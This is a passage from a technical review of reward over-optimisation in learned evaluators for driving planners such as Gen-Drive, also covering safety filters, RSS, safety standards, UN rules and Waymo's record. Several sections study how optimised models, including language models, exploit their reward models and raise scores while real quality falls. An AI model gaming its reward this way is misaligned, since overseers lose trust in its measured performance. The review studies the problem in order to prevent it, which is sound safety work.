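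The bound on divergence grows slowly with the number of plans. Choosing among 64 plans gives at most 3.17 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 plans. A planner with a tenth of a second to decide can't consider enough plans to diverge far this way. Huang and colleagues don't report the divergence of their fine-tuned planner, so it is unclear how much further it moved through fine-tuning.

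### The rise and fall in language models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in reward models. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

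The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

- **Best-of-N selection:** gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which would take about 1,400 samples to reach. Sixteen samples would give about four-fifths of the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for selection using results for up to 1,000 samples, then checked that it held for 60,000.

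Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons did no better than one, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot. Gen-Drive's evaluator trained for 50 passes, so if the result carries over to driving, labelling more situations would have been a better use of effort than the extra passes.

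During reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the original policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, the divergence of Gen-Drive's planner would be four times as large after 2,000 steps as after 1,000, although the planner's imitation term should slow the growth.

Removing the separate evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, so VL-DPO, the driving method that trains this way, could also be over-optimised.

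### Diffusion models that exploit their rewards

Exploitation is easy to see in image generators. In *GARDO* (2025), a diffusion model trained to produce legible text got better at the text while its images got worse. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) lists other common results, including oversaturated colours, exaggerated features and unnatural layouts. Exploitation also occurs in movement generators. *EasyTune* gives the example of a prompt for a person who squats, stands up and then walks forward. An over-optimised model may instead generate someone moving forward while still squatting.

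*Do Less, Achieve More* also warns that exploitation severely reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Gen-Drive chooses among sixteen scenes, which is useful only if they differ. Part of the fall after 1,000 steps could come from scenes that had become too similar. Testing each version with a single scene would help to check this, because the result would not depend on having different scenes to choose from.

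*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the exploitation to giving every round of noise removal the same final score, as Gen-Drive also does. Early rounds are mostly noise and have little connection with the final score. Late rounds can only adjust details, so rewarding them encourages the model to exaggerate whatever the reward favours. Yan and colleagues apply the preference reward only in the middle rounds. At the same score for visual appeal, their images did better on separate measures of quality and variety.

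### Driving planners that raise their scores

Most of the evidence from driving concerns hand-designed scores. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares published planners before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows three of these planners on NAVSIM. Heading jitter measures how much a planned path wobbles.

| Planner | PDM score | EPDMS | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
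|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

When ReCogDrive-2B was trained on the PDM score, which has no term for lane keeping, its lane keeping got much worse. EPDMS, which does count lane keeping, still rose, so this isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense. NoRD was trained on the same score and improved on every measure in the table. It started lower, so it had more room to improve. It can also choose only from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have kept it from choosing strange ones.

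Selection alone can cause similar problems if the search is long enough. TOAD repeatedly refines trajectories to raise their predicted PDM score. This left the actual PDM score almost unchanged at 94.9 but lowered EPDMS from 89.3 to 89.0, and longer searches lowered EPDMS further.

Scores based on human ratings have loopholes as well. The official rating in WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare situations, checks a trajectory only at three and five seconds, so a planner can deviate between those points without penalty. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated trajectories, so a planner can learn to copy whichever is easiest. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closes both loopholes in training by checking every second and combining all the rated trajectories with fixed weights.

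The clearest reversal comes from *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team at Toyota and the University of North Texas. The team adapted a diffusion planner to 13.2 kilometres of city driving. They first trained it by imitation, then fine-tuned it with an extended version of EPDMS as the reward for each four-second plan. The closed-loop test used 90 short events, half of which the original planner had failed in open loop.

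| Training | Score of the plans | Successful drives | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then rewarded for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Then rewarded for the motion the car executes | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, plus a human speed range | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The plans that earned the highest score led to the worst driving. After imitation, each plan began about 0.64 metres per second faster than the car was going, and fine-tuning on whole plans raised this to 0.70. Such an error barely affects the score: speeding up the start of a human trajectory by a full metre per second changed its score by less than 0.001. But the car executes only the first half-second of each plan before replanning, so it repeats the error each time and keeps gaining speed.

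Even a perfect evaluator of whole plans could miss this, so a better one wouldn't necessarily protect Gen-Drive. *Beyond the Benchmark* solves the problem by joining the parts of the plans that the car would execute and scoring the result. The size of the effect depends on the setting. On NAVSIM data, rewarding whole plans raised the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6%.

Learned rewards can also survive this kind of training, as *DriveReward*'s did in CARLA.

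### Limiting the planner and updating the evaluator

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the original planner or from human driving. It helps, but perhaps less than it seems to. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to their reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given distance from the original model stayed the same. The penalty only made training stop earlier along the same curve, although they warn that other settings might give a different result. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. The penalty delayed exploitation, but models that reached the same reward exploited it in similar ways.

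Unlike a KL penalty, Gen-Drive's imitation term compares the planner with recorded driving, so it can correct some of the original planner's faults. It didn't prevent the decline after 1,000 steps. Giving the term more weight might delay the decline, but would also limit improvement, and the term pulls the planner towards one recorded path even where another would be just as good. *GARDO* varies the strength of the regularisation during training to give the model more room to improve.

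The human speed range in *Beyond the Benchmark* is a narrower constraint that lowers the reward when the car's speed changes more in the first half-second than human drivers' speed does in similar conditions. It added 0.8 percentage points to the success rate, less than one event in 90. Scoring the executed motion instead of whole plans had already added 16.3 points, so fixing the reward raised the success rate far more than staying close to human driving did.

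Another option is to train an ensemble of evaluators and distrust plans on which they disagree. Suppose five evaluators score a familiar plan 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and a strange one 0.3, 1.0, 2.8, 3.9 and 4.5. The strange plan has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but ranking by the lowest score favours the familiar plan. This should catch errors that differ between networks but not errors in the labels, because five evaluators trained on GPT-4o's preference for "dynamic" plans would all learn that preference.

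*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* tested training against several different rewards at once to reduce exploitation. For driving, separate rewards for collisions, comfort and human preference would probably reduce exploitation more than five copies of one evaluator would, because they would share fewer errors.

Relabelling deals with the cause most directly. Engineers would fine-tune the planner for a few hundred steps, collect and label scenes from it, retrain the evaluator, and then resume fine-tuning. If the planner had learned a swerve that the evaluator overrates, the new comparisons would include the swerve, and retraining on them could correct its score. GPT-4o already labels Gen-Drive's pairs, so labelling another round would cost little.

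The new labels have to be correct, though. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a model trained together can develop the same blind spots. If GPT-4o rates the swerve higher, each round of relabelling will reinforce the mistake. People should therefore label at least some of the new scenes, especially those whose scores have risen most since the last round.

### Imagined cooperation

Gen-Drive's evaluator scores whole scenes, so a plan can get a high score because the planner has generated another driver who makes room. On the road, the ego vehicle can't control that driver. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether this happens in Gen-Drive, so it is an inference, but researchers have demonstrated it in closely related planners.

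*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that generate the car's actions and its surroundings as one sequence, then search for a sequence with a high reward. It describes these planners as "biased to believe that the environment will cooperate with them". In the paper's simplest test, the planner's car follows another that either brakes hard or speeds up, with equal probability and no warning. The planner earns reward for distance and loses 100 points for a crash.

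| Planner | Drives without a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for the highest reward in the data | 50.0% | 28.5 |
| Searches aggressively for high-reward sequences | 91.7% | 67.3 |
| Imitates the data | 100.0% | 58.0 |
| Plans for the worst likely response | 100.0% | 78.5 |

The first planner crashed every time the lead car braked. Villaflor and colleagues designed the last one, which uses separate models for the car's behaviour and for the response of its surroundings. It evaluates each possible behaviour against several responses and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case outcome.

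A merge shows how the same thing could happen in Gen-Drive. The ego vehicle can pull into a lane at 10 metres per second, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15. If the other driver does nothing, the cars touch after three seconds. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the speeds match after two and a half seconds with 8.75 metres to spare. Suppose the evaluator gives 2 to a merge in which the other driver brakes, 1 to waiting, and −10 to a collision, and the planner's model has the driver braking in 80% of merges. The average score for merging is:

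0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4

Waiting is the better choice. But if the ego vehicle merges in eight of the sixteen scenes, the other driver will almost certainly brake in at least one of them. That scene scores 2, so the ego vehicle merges. One time in five, the other driver doesn't brake, and the ego vehicle collides with the other car unless a later plan moves it out of the way.

Generating more scenes makes the problem worse. If the other driver would brake in only 5% of merges, the chance that the other driver brakes in at least one generated merging scene is 34% with eight scenes and 81% with 32. The evaluator is correct to approve such a scene, because a merge in which the other driver brakes is a good outcome, so an ensemble of evaluators or a person relabelling the scene would approve it too.

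Fine-tuning should be less vulnerable to over-optimisation than selection. It rewards merges that go well and penalises those that end in a collision over many batches, so it responds to something closer to the average outcome. The imitation term also helps because it covers the other road users.

The natural remedy for selection is to fix the ego vehicle's plan, generate several responses to it and average the scores. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) plans using the expected cost over other drivers' responses to each ego trajectory. For Gen-Drive, however, the average depends on how far below other outcomes the evaluator scores a collision, and its preference labels don't determine that gap. In the example, averaging favours waiting only if a collision scores below −3. A score of −2 would fit the same labels, but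 averaging would then favour merging. A separate limit on the probability of a collision would avoid this dependence on the collision score.

The 80% may also be wrong. People often merge after the other driver has already begun to make room, so merging and braking go together in recordings even when the merge didn't cause the braking. A planner that learns this pattern will overestimate how much other drivers cooperate when it forces its way in. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a model of traffic can look plausible and still miss the effects of the ego vehicle's behaviour. To learn those effects, researchers would need to know what the other driver would have done if the car had waited. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says that such data generally aren't available. Its planner instead penalises plans that require other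 drivers to depart from what they were predicted to do without the car's influence, using hand-set weights.

Planning for the other driver's worst response doesn't require exact probabilities, but it can make a car too cautious. If the other driver brakes 99% of the time, a worst-case planner still waits, even though the average score for merging is 1.88. *RACP* (2024) uses contingency planning, in which the car prepares a different continuation for each response and updates its estimate of which one is happening. At a junction where another vehicle may yield or turn, the car can start with a movement that is safe in both cases.

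Ignoring other drivers' reactions altogether would be a poor solution. *PerlAD* (2026) found that a planner drove better in closed loop as more of its training scenarios included traffic that reacted to it.

nuPlan could easily miss imagined cooperation. In reactive traffic, the simulated driver behind usually brakes once the car is in the lane, as the planner predicted. In the non-reactive traffic that Huang and colleagues used, some of the resulting crashes would be rear-end collisions, which nuPlan doesn't penalise. A more direct test would compare the scene that Gen-Drive selects with the other scenes in which the ego vehicle makes the same manoeuvre. If other drivers consistently brake harder in the selected scenes, and harder than real drivers do in that position, the planner is relying on help that it may not get.

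## Safeguards and evidence needed before use on public roads

Better labels and careful fine-tuning can reduce a scene evaluator's errors. A car on a public road also needs a safeguard to catch the remaining errors, and its operator needs evidence that crashes will be rare, neither of which a preference score provides.

### A planner that wins 99% of comparisons

Suppose careful judges compare a new planner with a cautious older one on ordinary five-second scenes, and prefer the new planner's driving 99% of the time. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.04 miles in five seconds, so a million miles contain 24 million such scenes. The judges would prefer the older planner in 240,000 of them. If the new planner crashes in one of every thousand of those scenes and is only slow or jerky in the rest, it crashes 240 times per million miles.

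TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The planner in the example therefore crashes 59 times as often as human drivers. To match them, it could crash in only one of every 59,000 comparisons it loses.

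A test of ordinary size would probably miss the planner's crashes. They occur in one scene in 100,000, so 10,000 comparisons have about a 90% chance of containing none. Even a perfect measurement of the win rate would help little, because removing every crash would raise it only from 99% to 99.001%.

Fine-tuning on the score has a related problem. It raises the average score, so it will accept a rare crash in return for frequent small gains, and preference labels can make a crash surprisingly cheap. Suppose labellers prefer an ordinary plan to a crash 999 times in 1,000. The best-fitting score gap under the Bradley-Terry model is ln 999, or 6.9. Suppose they also prefer a slightly quicker plan to the ordinary one 52.5% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.1. If the quicker plan crashes with probability p, its average advantage is:

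0.1 × (1 − p) − 6.9 × p

The advantage stays positive until p reaches 1.4%, so training on the average would favour a plan that crashes nearly once in 70 attempts, for a gain in speed that the judges barely noticed. The gap for a crash would have to be about 590,000 to lower the break-even point to the human crash rate of one crash in 5.9 million of these scenes. The labellers would then have to prefer the ordinary plan by odds of e^590,000 to one. Perfectly consistent labels wouldn't solve the problem, because they don't determine the size of the gap.

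nuPlan's hand-written average also lets a planner offset crashes with progress elsewhere, so writing the score by hand doesn't solve the problem. The usual approach is to assess some outcomes separately from the score.

### Filters before the evaluator

In the simplest design, a program discards every candidate plan that would hit something or leave the drivable area, and the evaluator ranks the rest. The car then can't choose a plan that would hit a cyclist, however highly the evaluator would rate it. Gen-Drive already uses these collision and drivable-area checks to label its training pairs, and a version for public roads could run them on every plan. No learned component should be able to switch the checks off, whereas the VLM in DriveJudge can switch off its collision rule.

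The filter guarantees only that the chosen plan avoids every object the car has detected, provided that those objects move as forecast and the map is right. It can't account for a pedestrian hidden behind a double-parked van, because she isn't in its input.

For a planner like Gen-Drive, the source of the filter's forecast matters. In the merging example, the other driver braked in the highest-scoring scene, so a filter that checks the plan against that scene will find no collision. The filter also needs to check the plan against other responses, including the one in which the other driver doesn't brake.

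A filter can also reject every candidate. If each of sixteen candidates has an 80% chance of failing in a difficult scene, and the failures are independent, all sixteen will fail in 2.8% of such scenes. Candidates from one generator tend to share faults, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### Constraints inside the generator

Engineers can reduce rejections by making the generator produce fewer bad plans. In *FeaXDrive*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced two diffusion planners and looked at the scenes where each scored zero. Leaving the drivable area was a cause in 69% of these scenes for DiffusionDrive and 57% for ReCogDrive.

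During training, *FeaXDrive* penalises paths that bend too sharply for the car's speed. The limit on curvature is the smaller of what the steering allows and a/v², where a is the greatest acceptable sideways acceleration and v is the speed. If a is 3 metres per second squared, the tightest acceptable turn has a radius of 75 metres at 15 metres per second, and about 8 metres at 5 metres per second. While generating a plan, the planner also measures how far the car's whole outline lies inside or outside the drivable area, and uses this to nudge the trajectory back towards the road in every round of noise removal.

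These constraints make violations rarer but don't rule them out. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so for penalties applied during training. Each training example is a recorded trajectory that already obeys the constraint, with noise added. When the noise is small, the trajectory still nearly obeys the constraint, so the penalty is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from it. Generation starts from pure noise, so a violation can appear early and survive into the late denoising rounds, where the network has rarely had to correct one in training.

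Nudging the plan during generation leaves some violations in place if the nudges are weak, and pushes the plan into a region where the network's estimates are unreliable if they are strong. Each nudge has to be larger when there are fewer rounds, so Gen-Drive's ten rounds would leave little room for small corrections. In a test with simulated bouncing balls, the guided balls avoided collisions by jittering, and similar motion in a car would be uncomfortable for passengers.

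Liang and colleagues train the network on complete runs of the generator, so it learns to correct its own violations. They also prove that the guided distribution concentrates entirely on permitted outputs as the noise goes to zero. A real generator takes a limited number of steps and stops at a small positive noise level, so the proof doesn't guarantee that every plan it produces is permitted.

Curvature and drivable-area constraints depend on accurate information about the car and the road. They include no assumptions about other drivers, so they can't prevent collisions with them.

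### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, sets explicit limits on what other drivers may do. Its rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the ego vehicle keeps accelerating through its response time and only then begins to brake. The smallest safe gap is:

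gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the response time. The ego vehicle accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The table shows the result and how it changes when one of these values is wrong.

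| Situation | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 25.7 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| The car ahead is really travelling at 13 m/s | 29.2 m |
| A wet road limits the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s² | 36.4 m |

A car that keeps 26 metres back is therefore safe in the first case and too close in the other three. RSS has similar rules for sideways gaps, right of way and areas the car can't see.

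Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), no road users collide if they all follow the rules. If only the ego vehicle follows them, it never causes a collision as RSS defines blame, but another road user can still hit it. Both results depend on correct distances and speeds, and on other drivers staying within the limits that RSS assumes. Engineers can choose very cautious limits, but the car will then struggle to merge into dense traffic. A learned evaluator could still decide which of the permitted gaps to take.

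### A fallback planner

A fallback planner takes over when no candidate is acceptable. PDM-Closed's emergency braking is a basic version. A stronger version keeps a stopping plan ready at all times:

1. The car starts with a plan that would bring it safely to a halt.
2. Before it executes the next second of a new plan, a simple program checks whether it could still stop safely from where that second ends.
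3. If it could, the car goes ahead and stores the new stopping plan.
4. If it couldn't, the car carries out the stopping plan it stored earlier.

In this design, the car keeps a stored plan for stopping that it can use even if the evaluator is badly wrong. The guarantee holds only if that plan stays safe, so the check has to allow for everything other drivers might do in the meantime. It also requires working brakes and a safe place to stop. Stopping in a live freeway lane or on a level crossing may be more dangerous than continuing.

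Regulators haven't settled every detail of how a car should respond to a fault or collision. A British paper from September 2026, summarised on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lists open questions about the "mitigated risk condition" that the car should reach, including how to define it and what the car must do afterwards.

A single perception error can defeat several of these safeguards at once. If the filter, the RSS check and the fallback planner all use the same list of detected objects, none of them can account for a cyclist missing from it. A separate detector would help, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

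### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of three voluntary standards that cover much of what a benchmark score leaves out. It addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as an evaluator that works as built but scores a swerve too highly. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. A nuPlan score covers a fixed list of scenario types, so it gives little information about hazards outside that list.

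ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking the component in use. For Gen-Drive's evaluator, the evidence would presumably include GPT-4o's error rate on each kind of manoeuvre, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

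UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, supported by evidence for each claim. It requires independent assessment, and indicators that reveal when an assumption in the argument proves false, such as the assumption that other drivers brake when the car merges. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test.

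### The new UN rules

The safety case is also the basis of the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved identical texts under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Under the 1958 treaty, whose members include the European Union and Japan, the rules bind the countries that apply them, and those countries accept each other's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, which covers the United States and China, the rules are a template. Each country decides whether to turn it into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

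The binding version, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties:

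- an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life
- test environments, including simulators, that meet strict criteria for credibility
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road
- a recorder for safety-relevant data in every vehicle

Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method of testing is enough. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. A high nuPlan score could therefore be one piece of evidence at most, and the manufacturer would first have to show that the simulator is credible. That would be hard for nuPlan's reactive traffic, in which even a recorded human drive scores only 80.3.

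To measure how realistic its simulator is, the self-driving company Waabi compares how its system drives in paired real and simulated situations, and it reports a realism score of 99.7%. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that regulators should have proof of realism before they rely on simulated driving tests. The score is an average, though, and like a win rate it could hide dangerous cases in the remaining 0.3%.

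A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the comparison with a competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, so two companies could choose different benchmarks and both comply.

Monitoring needs measures that warn of danger before crashes accumulate. A European Commission paper from October 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 88.3 out of 100, compared with 83.2 for time to collision. Time to collision has one of the two largest weights in nuPlan's score, while distance to the vehicle ahead has no term of its own. The result comes from one dataset, but it is a reason to test a score's terms against real crashes before trusting its weights.

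In the same UN discussions, Japan has warned that when a single network performs the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. An evaluator that outputs only one number would add to this problem.

National rules still differ. According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The US road-safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and will take comments until July 2027. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, but only for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour.

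### How Waymo uses its Critic

Waymo's accounts of its Driver, Simulator and Critic describe where a learned judge fits in a working driverless service. Besides helping to train the Driver in simulation, the Critic takes part in a cycle that starts with real drives, as Waymo describes:

1. The Critic flags moments when the car drove poorly.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and uses them as training data.
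3. The new version of the Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. A separate safety framework decides whether the new version may go on the road.

Waymo's Critic checks driving for faults ranging from safety and traffic-law violations to uncomfortable braking. It can examine far more driving than people could, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. Release also depends on other evaluation methods and human judgment. Neither of Waymo's posts mentions training the Critic on preference comparisons, so its success may not carry over to an evaluator trained that way, such as Gen-Drive's.

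Waymo's cars also have an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that one reason for such caution is that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

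This layer is more complex than the filters described above because it uses AI. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the layer, like the Critic, may share some of the Driver's blind spots.

### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of those miles. In that analysis, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than similar human drivers, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

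Miles driven on public roads provide evidence that a simulator score can't, because they include real sensor errors and real pedestrians and drivers who didn't behave as any model predicted. They also include help from remote staff, so the figures reflect the whole service and not just the planner.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Many of the 270 million miles were therefore driven by earlier versions. The total is also small for assessing the rarest outcomes, such as deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better than that, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, ideally all with the same software.

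Incidents in November 2026 showed the limits of judging driverless cars by their average performance. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

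Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have added to its crash rate. A hand-designed score could also miss them if it takes the drivable area from a stored map, because a lane that workers have closed with cones would still count as road.

The reasons Sataua reports for the ban describe what the cars did but don't identify which part of the software failed, so neither the ban nor the low crash rate is evidence for or against a particular reward. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. California will keep the restriction until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.
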